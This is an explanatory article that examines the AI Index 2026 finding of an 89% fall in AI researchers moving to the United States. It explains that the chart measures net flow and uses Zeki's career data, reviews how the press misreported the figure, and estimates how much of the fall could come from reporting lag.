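# The decline in AI researchers moving to the United States reported by the AI Index 2026

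## What did the AI Index 2026 say about researchers moving to the United States?

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual report on the state of artificial intelligence. The first edition appeared in 2017, and the ninth came out on 13 April 2026. One of the ninth edition's fifteen headline findings was that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone.

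News outlets in the United States, Europe and India soon repeated the figure. The published chart shows arrivals minus departures, though the wording suggests a count of arrivals alone. The data come from a private firm, and the latest value is about 312 people in a year.

### The AI Index and its data suppliers

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford project. A steering committee from universities and industry oversees the Index. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International co-chair the committee, which includes people from Anthropic, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Sha Sajadieh of Stanford leads the staff and edits the report.

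The staff do some of the counting themselves, for example of patents and publications. For much of the rest they rely on outside suppliers. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) they thank seven organizations for data:

- Epoch AI, a research group, for its list of notable AI models
- GitHub, for open-source software
- Lightcast, for job postings
- LinkedIn, for skills, hiring and migration
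- McKinsey, for company surveys
- Quid, for investment
- Zeki, for the careers of AI researchers and developers

The 89% figure is based on data from Zeki, a talent-data firm. Zeki finds people through their published AI work, follows their careers through public and purchased data, and supplies totals by country and year. The AI Index team turned those totals into charts and text. Zeki probably wrote the note on its methods in the report's appendix, since the note uses "we" to mean the firm ("We also purchase data from vetted vendors"). The note describes no check of Zeki's records against an independent source, although the mission statement on the project's web page, Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, promises "rigorously vetted" data. The vetting may well have happened, but readers can't tell from the report.

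### The claim and its wording

The claim appears in three prominent places, with small differences.

The AI Index 2026 first reports the decline in number 7 of its top takeaways. It puts the fall in researchers and developers moving to the country at 89% since 2017 and 80% in the last year. The report contrasts this with American private investment in AI, which reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's, and with the 1,953 new AI companies that investors funded in the United States. It concludes in the takeaway's heading that America's "ability to attract global talent is declining."

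The second is number 9 of the highlights that open chapter 1, on research and development. The AI Index 2026 gives the same two percentages there, but adds that the decline "is accelerating" and that the country "is attracting new talent at the lowest rate in over a decade." It also notes, as takeaway 7 does not, that the United States is still home to more AI talent than any other country.

The third is Stanford's own news summary, *Inside the AI Index*, published the same day. Lynch (2026) put the figure under the heading "America's Draw Fades." She also changed the noun, calling the people who live in the United States "researchers and developers," those moving in "experts," and those whose number dropped 89% "AI scholars."

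All of these labels refer to the same group. "AI authors and inventors," which the team used in section 1.8 of the report, where the underlying data appears, is the most accurate because Zeki identifies people by the research, data repositories or models they have contributed to. "Scholars" is the least accurate because the dataset includes company employees as well as academics, and only 42% of the American group hold a PhD.

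Neither percentage appears in the text of section 1.8. The section instead reports that the American figure peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and stood at 26.0 in 2025, a fall of 92%. The figure was higher in 2022 than in 2017, so the collapse came after 2022 and was not the steady decline that "dropped 89% since 2017" might suggest.

### Stock, gross inflow and net flow

Three different quantities are in play here, and the headline blurs two of them.

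- The *stock* is the number of people in a country at a given time.
- The *gross inflow* is the number who move in during a period, ignoring anyone who leaves.
- The *net flow* is arrivals minus departures over the period.

An imaginary country has 1,000 AI researchers. In the first year, 100 arrive and 60 leave. The table shows two possible versions of the second year and assumes, for simplicity, that nobody enters or quits the profession.

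| | Arrivals (gross inflow) | Departures | Net flow | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 60 | +40 | 1,040 |
| Second year, if more people leave | 100 | 92 | +8 | 1,048 |
| Second year, if fewer people arrive | 68 | 60 | +8 | 1,048 |

Net flow falls by 80% in both versions of the second year, but the number of researchers moving in stays the same in one and falls by only 32% in the other. In both versions, the country ends up with more researchers than it started with.

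"The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States" describes a gross inflow, but section 1.8 reports net flow, the number of people moving in minus the number moving out. It has no chart of arrivals alone. In the web version of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the chart directly beneath the 89% claim also shows net flow. The published evidence therefore shows a fall in net flow, which could reflect fewer arrivals, more departures, or both. Zeki's mobility data could show which, since they track inflows and outflows according to the appendix, but the AI Index team did not publish the two series separately.

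The same section has two facts that point the other way from the headline, and both deserve equal billing with it.

Zeki counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, more than in the next seven countries on the chart combined. India came second with 50,460, followed by Germany (48,520), the United Kingdom (34,370), Canada (31,450) and France (18,820). Relative to population, the United States ranked eighth, with about 65 per 100,000 inhabitants, well behind Switzerland and Singapore, which had about 110 each.

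Zeki's dataset leaves out China, so the United States has "more AI talent than any other country" only among the 21 countries that the team charted. The ranking doesn't show whether the United States has more AI authors and inventors than China.

The United States still gains more AI researchers than it loses. Its net flow in 2025 was 26.0, the largest of any country on the chart, followed by the United Kingdom's at 5.2. The AI Index 2026 says the United States "has remained net positive since 2020." If the 89% decline describes net flow, the balance was also positive in 2017, because an 89% fall that ends above zero must have started above zero.

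A country can, then, have the largest stock of researchers and the largest net gain while that gain is shrinking fast. Section 1.8 does not support the claim that researchers are deserting the United States or that its pool of talent has begun to shrink, though someone who hears "89% fewer researchers are moving to America" might conclude either.

### Two datasets on talent

Chapter 4 of the report, on the economy, also includes LinkedIn data on AI talent. This data is unrelated to Zeki's, so combining figures from the two chapters will lead to wrong conclusions.

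Zeki looks for people who have produced something, such as a paper, a data repository or a model, and has identified 658,000 of them outside China. LinkedIn starts from the profiles of its more than 1.3 billion members and classes them as AI talent if they have listed at least two AI engineering skills, or hold or have held a job that requires AI skills. LinkedIn can therefore count a data scientist at a bank who has never published anything, while Zeki can miss that person. Stanford HAI described the Zeki section as covering "a narrower slice" of talent activity than the labor market indicators in chapter 4.

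The units also differ. The Zeki charts count people. LinkedIn measures migration as arrivals minus departures per 10,000 members, and concentration as the share of a country's members who are AI talent. Chapter 4 describes the United States as a net importer of AI talent and does not mention the steep drop in chapter 1.

In May 2026, officials of the United Arab Emirates publicized a LinkedIn figure showing a 121% rise in AI talent concentration between 2019 and 2025. This figure and the 89% decline don't show that researchers are heading for the Gulf instead of California, because they measure different things. The 89% figure covers movement across borders among people with published AI work, while the LinkedIn figure describes the makeup of a country's LinkedIn membership and can rise without anyone moving.

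### How the press carried it

Most coverage focused on the report's comparison of the United States and China and used the migration figure as supporting evidence. The Decoder, a German technology site, gave it one sentence, about researchers "moving to the US." In the Fortune article *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, Rogelberg (2026) used Stanford's term "AI scholars" and wrote that the decline was "accelerating 80% in the past year alone," which misstates an 80% fall as an 80% acceleration. She noted that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving it. She also suggested that China's momentum in AI might be contributing to the slowdown, but this was her own conjecture. The AI Index team offered no cause for the drop and pointed only to immigration policy and where investment and jobs are located as relevant context.

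The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), published on 19 April, gives the least accurate account. Its section "The talent crisis" misreports the 80% fall in one year as a share of the whole decline since 2017. It also attributes the word "precipitous" to the report, but the word does not appear in takeaway 7, highlight 9 or section 1.8. Rogelberg had used "precipitously" in her own voice three days earlier. The article then speculates that researchers may be "increasingly choosing not to come," but net flow in a career database shows only where people ended up, not whether they chose to stay away, failed to get a visa, or never had an offer.

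Indian coverage was better on the sourcing. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) named Zeki, explained that the firm tracks people outside China, and gave the stock figures for India, Germany and the United States. It compared the 89% figure with India's own net outflow, the largest in the dataset at −16.9, and inferred that Indian talent "is beginning to stay home" because America has become less accessible. That could be true, but the −16.9 is itself a net figure, and one year's value can't show on its own whether fewer Indians left or more came back.

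Rogelberg, The Next Web and ThePrint all reported the 89% figure as a fall in the number of people moving to the United States. None mentioned that the chart behind it subtracts departures from arrivals. Their description is understandable, since Stanford's own summary uses the same wording.

### Changes since April

Stanford HAI has revised parts of the report since its release. The table compares the April PDF of chapter 1, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), with the copy of the full report circulating by August 2026.

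| | April PDF | Later full PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models in 2025, United States | 50 | 59 |
| Notable AI models in 2025, China | 30 | 35 |
| Notable AI models in 2025, South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| People whose drinking water needs GPT-4o's yearly water use may exceed | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| AI authors and inventors in the United States, 2025 | 220,520 | 220,520 |
| US net flow, 2025 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
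| Fall in researchers and developers moving to the United States since 2017 | 89% | 89% |

The model counts rose because the team used a newer snapshot of Epoch AI's database, dated 22 April instead of 12 February. The water figure changed by exactly a factor of ten, so the team seems to have corrected an error. Other figures still differ between versions. For example, generative AI adoption in the United Arab Emirates is 64% in the later PDF but 54% in Lynch.

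The text, country figures and definition of net flow in Section 1.8 are the same in both PDFs, as is the wording of highlight 9. In November 2026, Stanford HAI still had the 89% figure on the chapter's web page, next to the revised model and water figures.

The 2025 value stayed at 26.0 after the team corrected the report, but this is weak evidence that it is right. The team refreshed the Epoch AI data and got different counts for the same year. They did not refresh the Zeki data, and the mobility chart credits "Zeki Data, 2025" in both versions. Nobody outside Zeki can tell from the revised report whether the firm would still get 26.0 if it ran the same count again today.

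## Who is counted, and how many people does the 89% stand for?

The US value of 26.0 for 2025 is an average of monthly head counts, or 312 people over the year. Arrivals alone were probably well above 312, and they may have fallen by much less than 89%.

### The people Zeki looks for

Tom Hurd, who founded Zeki, used to lead counter-terrorism and homeland security work for the British government. In an interview with Bordoloi (2025), he said the company grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials urgently needed the best epidemiologists but had little data on how well individual scientists performed. Zeki now scores scientists and engineers using more than 30,000 sources. It tracks papers, patents, career milestones and hackathons, and uses AI to match records that seem to belong to the same person. Technology companies use the results to find recruits, investors use them to judge a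 company's research staff, and governments can use them to track where talent moves.

In the appendix of the Stanford HAI report, Zeki calls the 658,000 people it has identified "top AI talent" and contrasts them with people who only apply existing technology. A doctoral student who publishes a new training method would count, but even a highly skilled consultant who sets up chatbots for insurance companies would not.

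The note gives no cutoff, such as a minimum number of papers or citations, so it's hard to tell how selective "top" is. Bordoloi described Zeki's target as the top 1% in fields such as AI and biotechnology. That can't describe the group in the AI Index, because if 658,000 people were the top 1% of AI, the field would have almost 66 million members outside China.

The group's education also suggests that it was selected broadly. In the United States, 42% hold a PhD and 34% have a master's degree as their highest qualification, while in India only 19% hold a PhD. Some people in the group work on things other than language models. Stanford HAI lists healthcare and bioinformatics, computer vision, and software engineering among the most common specialties. The mobility chart would look the same whether a net gain of a hundred people consisted of medical imaging specialists or engineers at OpenAI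 and Anthropic.

Two further limits are less clear. Zeki includes people at companies and academic institutions, so it may leave out those at independent nonprofits and government laboratories, although the note also mentions people moving into and out of government. Zeki also excludes "records that began prior to 2010." If a record is a single job, a professor who has held the same post since 2005 might be missing until she changes jobs. If a record is a whole career, a large share of senior researchers is missing.

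### Twenty-one countries

The mobility chart covers these countries:

- **Americas:** Brazil, Canada and the United States
- **Europe:** Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom
- **Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
- **Asia-Pacific:** Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea

China is the most important omission. The list also has no African country, nothing from Eastern Europe, and no Iran, Pakistan, Taiwan or Turkey.

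Zeki's 2025 stocks for the 21 countries add up to about 523,500 people. The other 134,500 or so of the 658,000, about one in five, presumably live in other countries or in places Zeki doesn't know.

Zeki published results for a wider group in its own annual report on AI talent, announced in April 2025, a year before the AI Index came out. The press release, Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025), refers to the "Top 800,000 Talent in AI." According to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025), the report covered 115 countries, again without China. The AI Index does not explain why its dataset is smaller.

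The first of ten predictions in the press release is that the United States would "no longer be the destination of choice" for top AI talent in 2025. The AI Index figure fits that prediction, but both come from the same company. That doesn't make the figure wrong, though an independent count would be better confirmation.

### How Zeki decides where someone lives

Zeki assigns each person a country for each year, based on the location of the job on their career timeline. If the timeline has a gap, or the latest job has no end date, Zeki carries the last known country forward, so late profile updates can hide recent moves. A "move" is presumably a change of country from one job to the next, though the note doesn't define the term.

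Nationality doesn't affect whether someone counts as an arrival or a departure. An American who comes home from a job in London is an arrival, and an Indian engineer who returns to Bangalore after ten years in Seattle is a departure. The figure therefore does not measure how many foreigners the United States admits.

Many foreign researchers first come to the United States for a master's degree or a PhD, and the count may miss their arrival. Zeki keeps education on a separate timeline, and the note ties a person's country to their "experience," which seems to mean jobs. Someone who arrives as a student and then takes a first job in California may have no earlier job abroad to move from. Unless Zeki treats a doctoral position as a job, that person might never be counted as an arrival. They would still be counted as a departure if they later took a job in Toronto. This is an inference from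 a short note, but if it's right, the net flow understates how many researchers the United States gains from abroad.

### From 26.0 to 312 people

The vertical axis of the mobility chart is labeled "12-month rolling avg.," but neither the chart nor the text beside it gives a unit. The value 26.0 could reasonably be read as 26 people, or as 26,000, because the chart of stocks in the same section is in thousands. It could even be a rate, like LinkedIn's migration figures.

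The decimals show that each value on the chart is an average of twelve monthly net flows, counted in people. Net flow in any one month is a whole number of people, so the average is a whole number divided by 12. To two decimal places, it must end in .00, .08, .17, .25, .33, .42, .50, .58, .67, .75, .83 or .92. All 21 values on the chart do, including the United Kingdom's 5.17 and India's −16.92. Only 12 of the 100 possible endings qualify, so the chance that 21 unrelated values would all have one of them is far below one in a trillion.

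The values are therefore people per month, averaged over twelve months, so multiplying by 12 gives the total. France's value of 0.08 means that one more person arrived than left, and the American value of 26.0 means that 312 more people arrived than left.

The decimals also show that each 2025 value is a single reading of the rolling average. If the AI Index team had averaged the year's twelve readings, most of the results would have been finer fractions. Each value therefore covers one twelve-month period, presumably the calendar year 2025, but the chart gives no end date. If Zeki delivered the data before December, the period includes part of 2024.

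The missing unit has misled readers outside Stanford too. ThePrint reported India's "net outflow of AI talent of -16.9" without giving a unit. That figure corresponds to a net outflow of 203 people over the twelve months.

A gain of 312 is about 0.14% of the American stock of 220,520, or one person in 707. A balance this small is sensitive to small errors. If Zeki's matching software confuses two people with the same name, one in Boston and one in Berlin, the merged record could show a move that never happened. Such errors probably run in both directions and largely cancel out, but even a slight bias in one direction would change the 312 by a lot. If the true balance were 300 people higher, the 89% fall would become 78%, and the 80% fall would become 61%.

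### The values for 2017 and 2024

Section 1.8 of the report gives values for the United States only for 2022 and 2025. Readers can estimate two more from the headline percentages if the AI Index team calculated those percentages from the same series. It very probably did, since the report has no other series on the movement of AI authors and inventors.

If 26.0 is 80% below the 2024 value, that value was 130 (26.0 ÷ 0.20). If it is 89% below the 2017 value, that value was about 236 (26.0 ÷ 0.11).

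| Year | Net flow per month | Net flow over twelve months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 236 | about 2,840 | Estimate from the 89% |
| 2022 | 324.6 | 3,895 | Value in the report |
| 2024 | about 130 | about 1,560 | Estimate from the 80% |
| 2025 | 26.0 | 312 | Value in the report |

The percentages are rounded, so the estimates are approximate. Anything from 226 to 248 a month in 2017, or from 127 to 133 in 2024, would give the same rounded percentages. The exact values should be in the public data that Stanford HAI shares on Google Drive.

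The vertical axis of the American chart has labels from 0 to 350, which fits a balance that was positive throughout. The report's remark that the United States has "remained net positive since 2020" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the balance was negative before then.

An earlier chart from Zeki is harder to reconcile with the AI Index. Tech.co reported that in Zeki's 2025 report, the rolling average for the United States had been falling since late 2022 and had reached the "break even" point, or about zero. Zeki published that report in April 2025, so its latest reading must have covered mostly months from 2024. That reading should have been close to the 130 that the AI Index implies for 2024, rather than about zero.

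Late profile updates are a likelier explanation for the difference between the two reports than the number of countries covered. Updates made after April 2025 would have raised the 2024 figure. The earlier report covered 94 more countries, but one would expect these to increase the American gain, not eliminate it.

### Rise, fall and "acceleration"

On these estimates, the net flow of AI researchers to the United States rose by about 37% between 2017 and 2022. It then fell by about 60% between 2022 and 2024, and by another 80% between 2024 and 2025. The 2025 value is 89% below the 2017 value and 92% below the 2022 peak.

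An English-language summary from Fudan University in Shanghai correctly described the 89% as a fall in "net talent inflows," which most news coverage did not, but it measured the fall "from the 2017 peak," when the peak was actually in 2022. The AI Index doesn't explain why its headline starts from 2017, which was neither the peak nor the first year of Zeki's data.

The choice of starting year makes little difference to the finding of a steep fall, because the 2025 value of 26.0 is so close to zero. Any earlier year with a net flow of 130 or more would give a fall of at least 80%. The exact figure of 89% is therefore not very informative, and the finding depends almost entirely on whether 26.0 is right.

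The AI Index team also wrote that the decline "is accelerating." In percentage terms it clearly is. In numbers of people it has hardly changed:

- From 2022 to 2024, the twelve-month balance fell by about 2,335 people, or roughly 1,170 a year.
- From 2024 to 2025, it fell by about 1,250.

When a quantity falls by about the same amount every year, the percentage fall grows because the base shrinks. If the balance falls by another 1,250 people in 2026, it will become negative, a fall of about 400%. Percentages work poorly for a number that can pass through zero, so "the annual gain has shrunk by about 1,200 people a year since 2022" would be a clearer description.

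### How much of the decline came in the last year

The estimates also show how far off The Next Web was in placing 80% of the decline since 2017 in the last year.

Net flow fell from 236 a month in 2017 to 26 a month in 2025, a drop of 210. In the last year alone it fell from 130 to 26, a drop of 104, which is about half of the decline since 2017. Because the two percentages are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 45% to 54%.

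If The Next Web's version were true, the 2024 value would have been about 194, and the headline figure for the last year's fall would have been 87% instead of 80%.

The last year accounts for an even smaller share of the decline when measured from the 2022 peak. Monthly net flow has dropped by about 299 since then, and 104 of that, or 35%, came in the last year. Most of the decline had happened by the end of 2024, so events in 2025 can't explain most of it.

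### Arrivals may have fallen much less than 89%

All of these figures are balances, meaning arrivals minus departures, so arrivals may have fallen much less than the balance did, as in the earlier example of the imaginary country. How much less depends on departures, which the AI Index does not report.

The table below adds an assumed number of departures, the same every year, to the net flows from the previous table. The first column is purely illustrative.

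| Assumed departures each year | Arrivals in 2017 | Arrivals in 2024 | Arrivals in 2025 | Fall since 2017 | Fall in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,840 | 1,560 | 312 | 89% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 3,840 | 2,560 | 1,312 | 66% | 49% |
| 2,500 | 5,340 | 4,060 | 2,812 | 47% | 31% |
| 5,000 | 7,840 | 6,560 | 5,312 | 32% | 19% |

Departures of 5,000 would be about 2.3% of the AI researchers in the United States in 2025, which doesn't seem too high for a mobile profession. If departures stayed at that level, arrivals would have fallen by about a third since 2017. The fall in arrivals would be smaller if departures rose over the period, and larger if they dropped.

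Net flow is arrivals minus departures, so the headline and the chart can both be literally true, with arrivals and net flow each down 89%, only if departures also fell by 89%. The United States would then be losing far fewer researchers than before, which readers would not expect from the phrase "its ability to attract global talent is declining." Such large falls in both arrivals and departures could also mean that the database did not yet include many recent moves.

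The same confusion appeared in coverage of Zeki's earlier report. Tech.co wrote that "the influx of new AI workers to the United States has dwindled to nothing," then explained in the next paragraph that arrivals and departures had become equal. Thousands of people a year can still be arriving when the same number are leaving.

### Moves that the figure seems to leave out

Adding up the 21 values also tests which moves Zeki counted. Anyone who moves from one listed country to another adds one to the new country's balance and subtracts one from the old country's. If Zeki counted only these moves, the 21 balances would add up to zero. If it also counted moves to and from the rest of the world, the total would be the 21 countries' combined net gain or loss. Since they include the United States, much of Western Europe and the richest Gulf states, one would expect a clear gain.

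Over the twelve months, eight of the countries had a combined net gain of 502 people, 312 of them in the United States. Eleven countries had a combined net loss of 498, and Italy and Japan had no net change. Across all the countries, the net gain was 4 people.

A few moves with an unknown origin might explain the remaining 4. Rounding doesn't, because each value on the chart corresponds to exactly one whole number of people. The total is very close to zero, which suggests that the AI Index figures leave out almost all moves to and from countries not on the list.

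This is an inference, since the appendix doesn't mention such a restriction. Gains and losses with the rest of the world could also have canceled out by chance, but they would have had to cancel to within 4 people, even though about a fifth of the people Zeki tracks seem to live outside the 21 countries.

The scales of the charts also fit this reading. Nineteen of the countries have an axis that runs from −40 to 40, while the American axis goes up to 350 and India's goes down to −350. If the balances must add up to zero, the United States' gain of 324.6 a month means that losses elsewhere must total the same amount, and India's chart is the only one with an axis long enough to show a loss that large.

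If the inference is right, a researcher who moves from a university in Beijing, Tehran or Taipei to a laboratory in California isn't counted in the American figure, and neither is one who moves the other way. Leaving out these moves could make the American balance look too low or too high, and the trend since 2022 too steep or too gentle.

China matters most here because it produces more AI publications than any other country. The AI Index team used the 89% as evidence about America's ability to attract "global talent," but the figure appears to cover only moves between the United States and 20 other countries.

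## How much of the 2025 fall could come from late data?

Late data could explain most, and perhaps all, of the 80% fall between 2024 and 2025. Career databases undercount moves in the latest year because of *reporting lag*, the delay between a person's move and its appearance in the data. Zeki describes two remedies for this problem, but neither would fix it. Lag is a much weaker explanation for the decline between 2022 and 2024, because people had longer to report those moves.

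### How a move reaches the database

If an engineer left a job in Bangalore for one in Seattle in March 2025, several things would have to happen before she added one to the figure for net migration to the United States.

1. She updates her public profile, say in August.
2. A data company collects the new version of the profile, perhaps in October.
3. Zeki obtains the record and matches it to the right person.
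4. She publishes AI research, a dataset or a model, if she hasn't already. Until then, Zeki doesn't count her as an AI author or inventor at all.

If Zeki compiles its figures in September, the engineer is still in Bangalore.

The last step can take years. When the engineer qualifies, her career timeline should place the move in 2025, so the counts for past years keep gaining people. A count made in 2025 misses a researcher who moved that year and will first publish in 2027, although it can include one who moved in 2019 and first published in 2023.

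Other users of career data have studied the first two steps. In its *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, names late profile updates and infrequent collection as the two main sources of lag. Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026) used Revelio's monthly records of American LinkedIn profiles in *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* and found a median gap of 58 days between collections of the same profile. Collection alone therefore usually delays the data by weeks rather than years.

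They also found that about one in five users had edited the title or description of a job they had already left, typically more than four years after leaving it. These edits show that someone's record of a past year can still change years later, but they don't measure how late people report a move, because they concern wording rather than location.

### Last Known Residency

When a profile is out of date, Zeki keeps using the person's last known country, a rule it calls "Last Known Residency" in the appendix of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

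This is a sensible way to count how many researchers live in a country, because most people with an old profile haven't emigrated, and dropping them would make the totals jump around. But when the same rule is used to measure migration, it counts an unreported move as no move. The engineer is still counted in India, so her move is missing from both India's departures and the United States' arrivals. A researcher who left California for Toronto without updating his profile is likewise still counted in the United States. If arrivals and departures go missing at similar rates, every country's measured net migration shrinks toward zero.

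The same error barely affects the stock: missing 1,500 net arrivals would lower the American total by only 0.7%.

Zeki also seems to have compiled the data during 2025, since its explanation of the rule refers to 2025 as "the current year" and the mobility chart credits "Zeki Data, 2025." People who moved that summer would have had only a few months to report it. Stanford HAI was more careful with patents. It ended that series at 2024 because of "notable delays" in the data and said that publication data have the same problem, but it ran the mobility chart to 2025 with no such warning beside it.

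### What a rolling average can't do

Zeki also smooths all its mobility trends with a 12-month moving average. It says in the appendix that this reduces "volatility caused by delayed profile updates."

Averaging smooths out noise, such as a net gain of 120 people one month and 80 the next, but it can't restore moves that are missing from the data. Suppose the true gain is 100 people every month, and the share already recorded falls steadily from 60% for January to 5% for December. The recorded values are then 60, 55, 50 and so on down to 5. Their average is 32.5, so the last point on the smoothed line is about two-thirds too low.

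Averaging limits the effect of a short lag. If December were missing entirely and the other months were complete, the average would fall by only 8%. Lag could produce an 80% fall only if most of the year's data were missing.

Revelio Labs also reports rates over a rolling twelve months, but it corrects for lag first. It compares old snapshots of companies' workforces with later ones to see how many moves the old ones missed, then adds an estimate of the moves still missing from recent months. Revelio Labs calls this a "nowcasting model" of people joining and leaving companies. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), an economics paper, uses these adjusted series throughout. Zeki's note doesn't mention a comparable correction.

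Late reports also distort recent counts outside labor data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tracks reports of deepfakes and multiplies the count for the latest month by up to five, to prevent an artificial "drop-off" in late 2025. Only the last four months need correcting, because 97.7% of recent incidents are recorded within four months. For late data alone to explain the fall in researchers moving to the United States, the multiplier for the whole of 2025 would have to be five times the one for 2024.

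### How much lag would it take?

If arrivals and departures are equally delayed, the recorded net flow is the true net flow multiplied by the share of moves already visible.

Suppose the United States really gained 2,000 researchers in both 2024 and 2025. If 78% of the 2024 moves were visible when Zeki compiled the data, it would have recorded a gain of 1,560. If only 15.6% of the 2025 moves were visible, it would have recorded a gain of 312. The AI Index gives or implies these same values, and the difference between them is an 80% fall, even though the actual gain in this example was the same in both years.

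If some of the decline is real, a shorter lag could account for the rest. For example, if the true gain fell by 40%, from 2,000 to 1,200, and Zeki's data included only 26% of the 2025 moves, a third of the share for 2024, Zeki would record a gain of 312.

| True fall from 2024 to 2025 | Visible share for 2025, compared with 2024, that gives a recorded fall of 80% |
|---|---|
| None | One fifth |
| 20% | One quarter |
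| 40% | One third |
| 60% | One half |
| 80% | The same share |

Whether a ratio as low as one fifth is realistic depends on how long moves take to appear in the data. Suppose Zeki compiled the data at the end of 2025, and that moves appear at an even rate over the two years after they happen. On average, the data would then include a quarter of the 2025 moves and three quarters of the 2024 moves. The ratio would be one third, so unchanged migration would look like a 67% fall.

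If people are most likely to report a move right away and become less likely to as time passes, the artificial fall can't be larger than that. Lag alone could produce an 80% fall only if moves were slow to start appearing in the data. For example, if no move appears until five months after it happens, and moves then appear at an even rate over the following year, about 17% of the 2025 moves and 91% of the 2024 moves would be visible, an artificial fall of 81%. A delay like that is plausible when data pass from a profile to a collector to Zeki, but Zeki hasn't published its lag.

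All of this assumes that arrivals and departures appear in the data equally fast. If arrivals appear more slowly, a much smaller lag could produce the recorded fall. For example, if 5,000 researchers arrived and 3,440 left in each year, the true annual gain would be 1,560. If the 2024 data were complete but only half of the 2025 arrivals and 64% of the 2025 departures were visible, the recorded gain would fall to about 300.

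Some departures could also be missing from the 2025 data. Revelio Labs found that lag varies with occupation, location, company size and industry, and both it and Zeki note that people are especially slow to update their profiles after a layoff. If a laid-off researcher returns to their home country, the move might therefore show up late. If there are many such people, the American balance for 2025 is even lower than 26.0.

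### An earlier Zeki release

The best available test is to compare the AI Index with Zeki's April 2025 report. Tech.co described the report's last US figure as "break even," while the AI Index implies a gain of about 130 people a month.

A long reporting lag would produce this pattern, because the latest value is close to zero when it first comes out and rises as more moves are recorded. A fairer comparison is between two values that were each the latest available at the time. The latest value was about zero in the spring 2025 release and 26.0 in the AI Index, so by this comparison the American balance didn't fall.

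Early 2025 can't easily explain the gap. If Zeki's chart ran to March 2025 and the gain in 2024 was a steady 130 a month, the United States would have had to lose about 390 researchers a month in the first quarter of 2025 to bring the average down to zero, then gain about 165 a month for the rest of the year to end it with a gain of 312. If the monthly gain fell during 2024, the swing would be less extreme but still odd.

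The two releases cover different groups of people. Quinn reported in *Is America Losing Its Edge In the Global Race for AI Talent?* that Zeki's 2025 release counted 322,000 top AI professionals in the United States, about 100,000 more than the AI Index did. If this difference in coverage explains the gap in net migration, the people missing from the AI Index must have had a net loss of roughly 1,500 a year, about enough to offset the net gain among the rest. That seems unlikely, but "break even" is a journalist's reading of a chart, so the comparison is only suggestive.

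But the decline on that chart began in late 2022, and moves from 2022 and most of 2023 had more than a year to show up in the data before Zeki compiled it. Late data probably exaggerated the end of the decline but didn't create all of the decline.

### India and the other countries

India's net outflow had become surprisingly small, although Indian news coverage, including ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026), concentrated on its size. Stanford HAI describes India's flow as "sharply negative" until it "rebounds near the end" of the series. The AI Index doesn't print the earlier values, but India's axis runs down to −350, so the lowest value was probably below −300. At −16.9, the outflow had shrunk by about 95%, compared with a 92% fall in the American gain from its peak.

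A long lag in the data would explain both the US fall and India's rebound, but so would a real drop in the number of Indians moving to the United States, because each move counts as both a departure from India and an arrival in the United States. India's rebound is therefore not independent evidence of late data.

The size of the outflow is more informative. Quinn reported, again from Zeki's 2025 release, that more than 10,000 of India's top AI people had moved to the United States in the previous five years, an average of over 2,000 a year. In the AI Index data, India's net loss to all destinations in 2025 was 203. Either far fewer people left, far more came back, or most of the moves weren't in the data yet. A change that large within a year or so is possible, but late data is the less dramatic explanation.

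Zeki Data had predicted that India would become "a consumer, not a provider" of talent in 2025. The AI Index still shows a small net outflow from India that year. If late updates arrive, that outflow should grow, taking the figure further from the prediction.

The other countries' balances are less useful for judging the effect of late data. Seventeen of the 21 had balances of 43 people or fewer in either direction. Late data would produce small balances like these, but according to Stanford HAI, most of these countries had always stayed fairly close to zero.

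Canada's change is harder to explain by late data. It had a strong net inflow around 2020 and a net outflow of 7.1 a month in 2025. Equal delays in recording arrivals and departures can shrink a net inflow but can't turn it into a net outflow. Either the flow really reversed, or departures appeared in the data sooner than arrivals.

### The case for a real slowdown

The fall could also reflect a real drop in migration. *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), from the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG), reports that international moves by highly skilled people fell by about 12% between 2024 and 2025. Moves fell by 19% among researchers and by at least 10% among AI workers. BCG's figures may also lag, but they suggest that at least some of the slowdown is real.

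A general slowdown of that size wouldn't explain the American figure by itself, because a 19% fall in both arrivals and departures would reduce the balance by only 19%. But if departures stayed at 5,000 a year, as in the earlier table, a 19% drop in arrivals alone would be enough. A real slowdown could therefore explain the figure with only a moderate fall in arrivals, as long as departures didn't fall too. Tighter immigration policy or weaker hiring could cause such a fall.

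Zeki's own hiring data offer some support. According to Quinn, monthly hiring of software engineers at the fifteen leading American AI companies passed 3,000 in 2020. Layoffs followed after 2023, and hiring recovered only slightly in 2025. That timing fits the decline up to 2024 better than a further sharp fall in 2025. The layoffs would also have worsened the lag, since people are slowest to update their profiles when they are laid off.

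Most likely, there has been a real decline since 2022 and late data exaggerates the 2025 fall. The published figures are not enough to separate the two effects precisely.

### What would settle it

Zeki could answer most of the question by running the same count again. The two readings predict different results.

| | If late data caused most of the fall | If migration to the United States really fell |
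|---|---|---|
| US value for 2025, recalculated a year later | Rises well above 26 | Stays near 26 |
| India's net outflow for 2025, recalculated | Grows | Stays near 17 |
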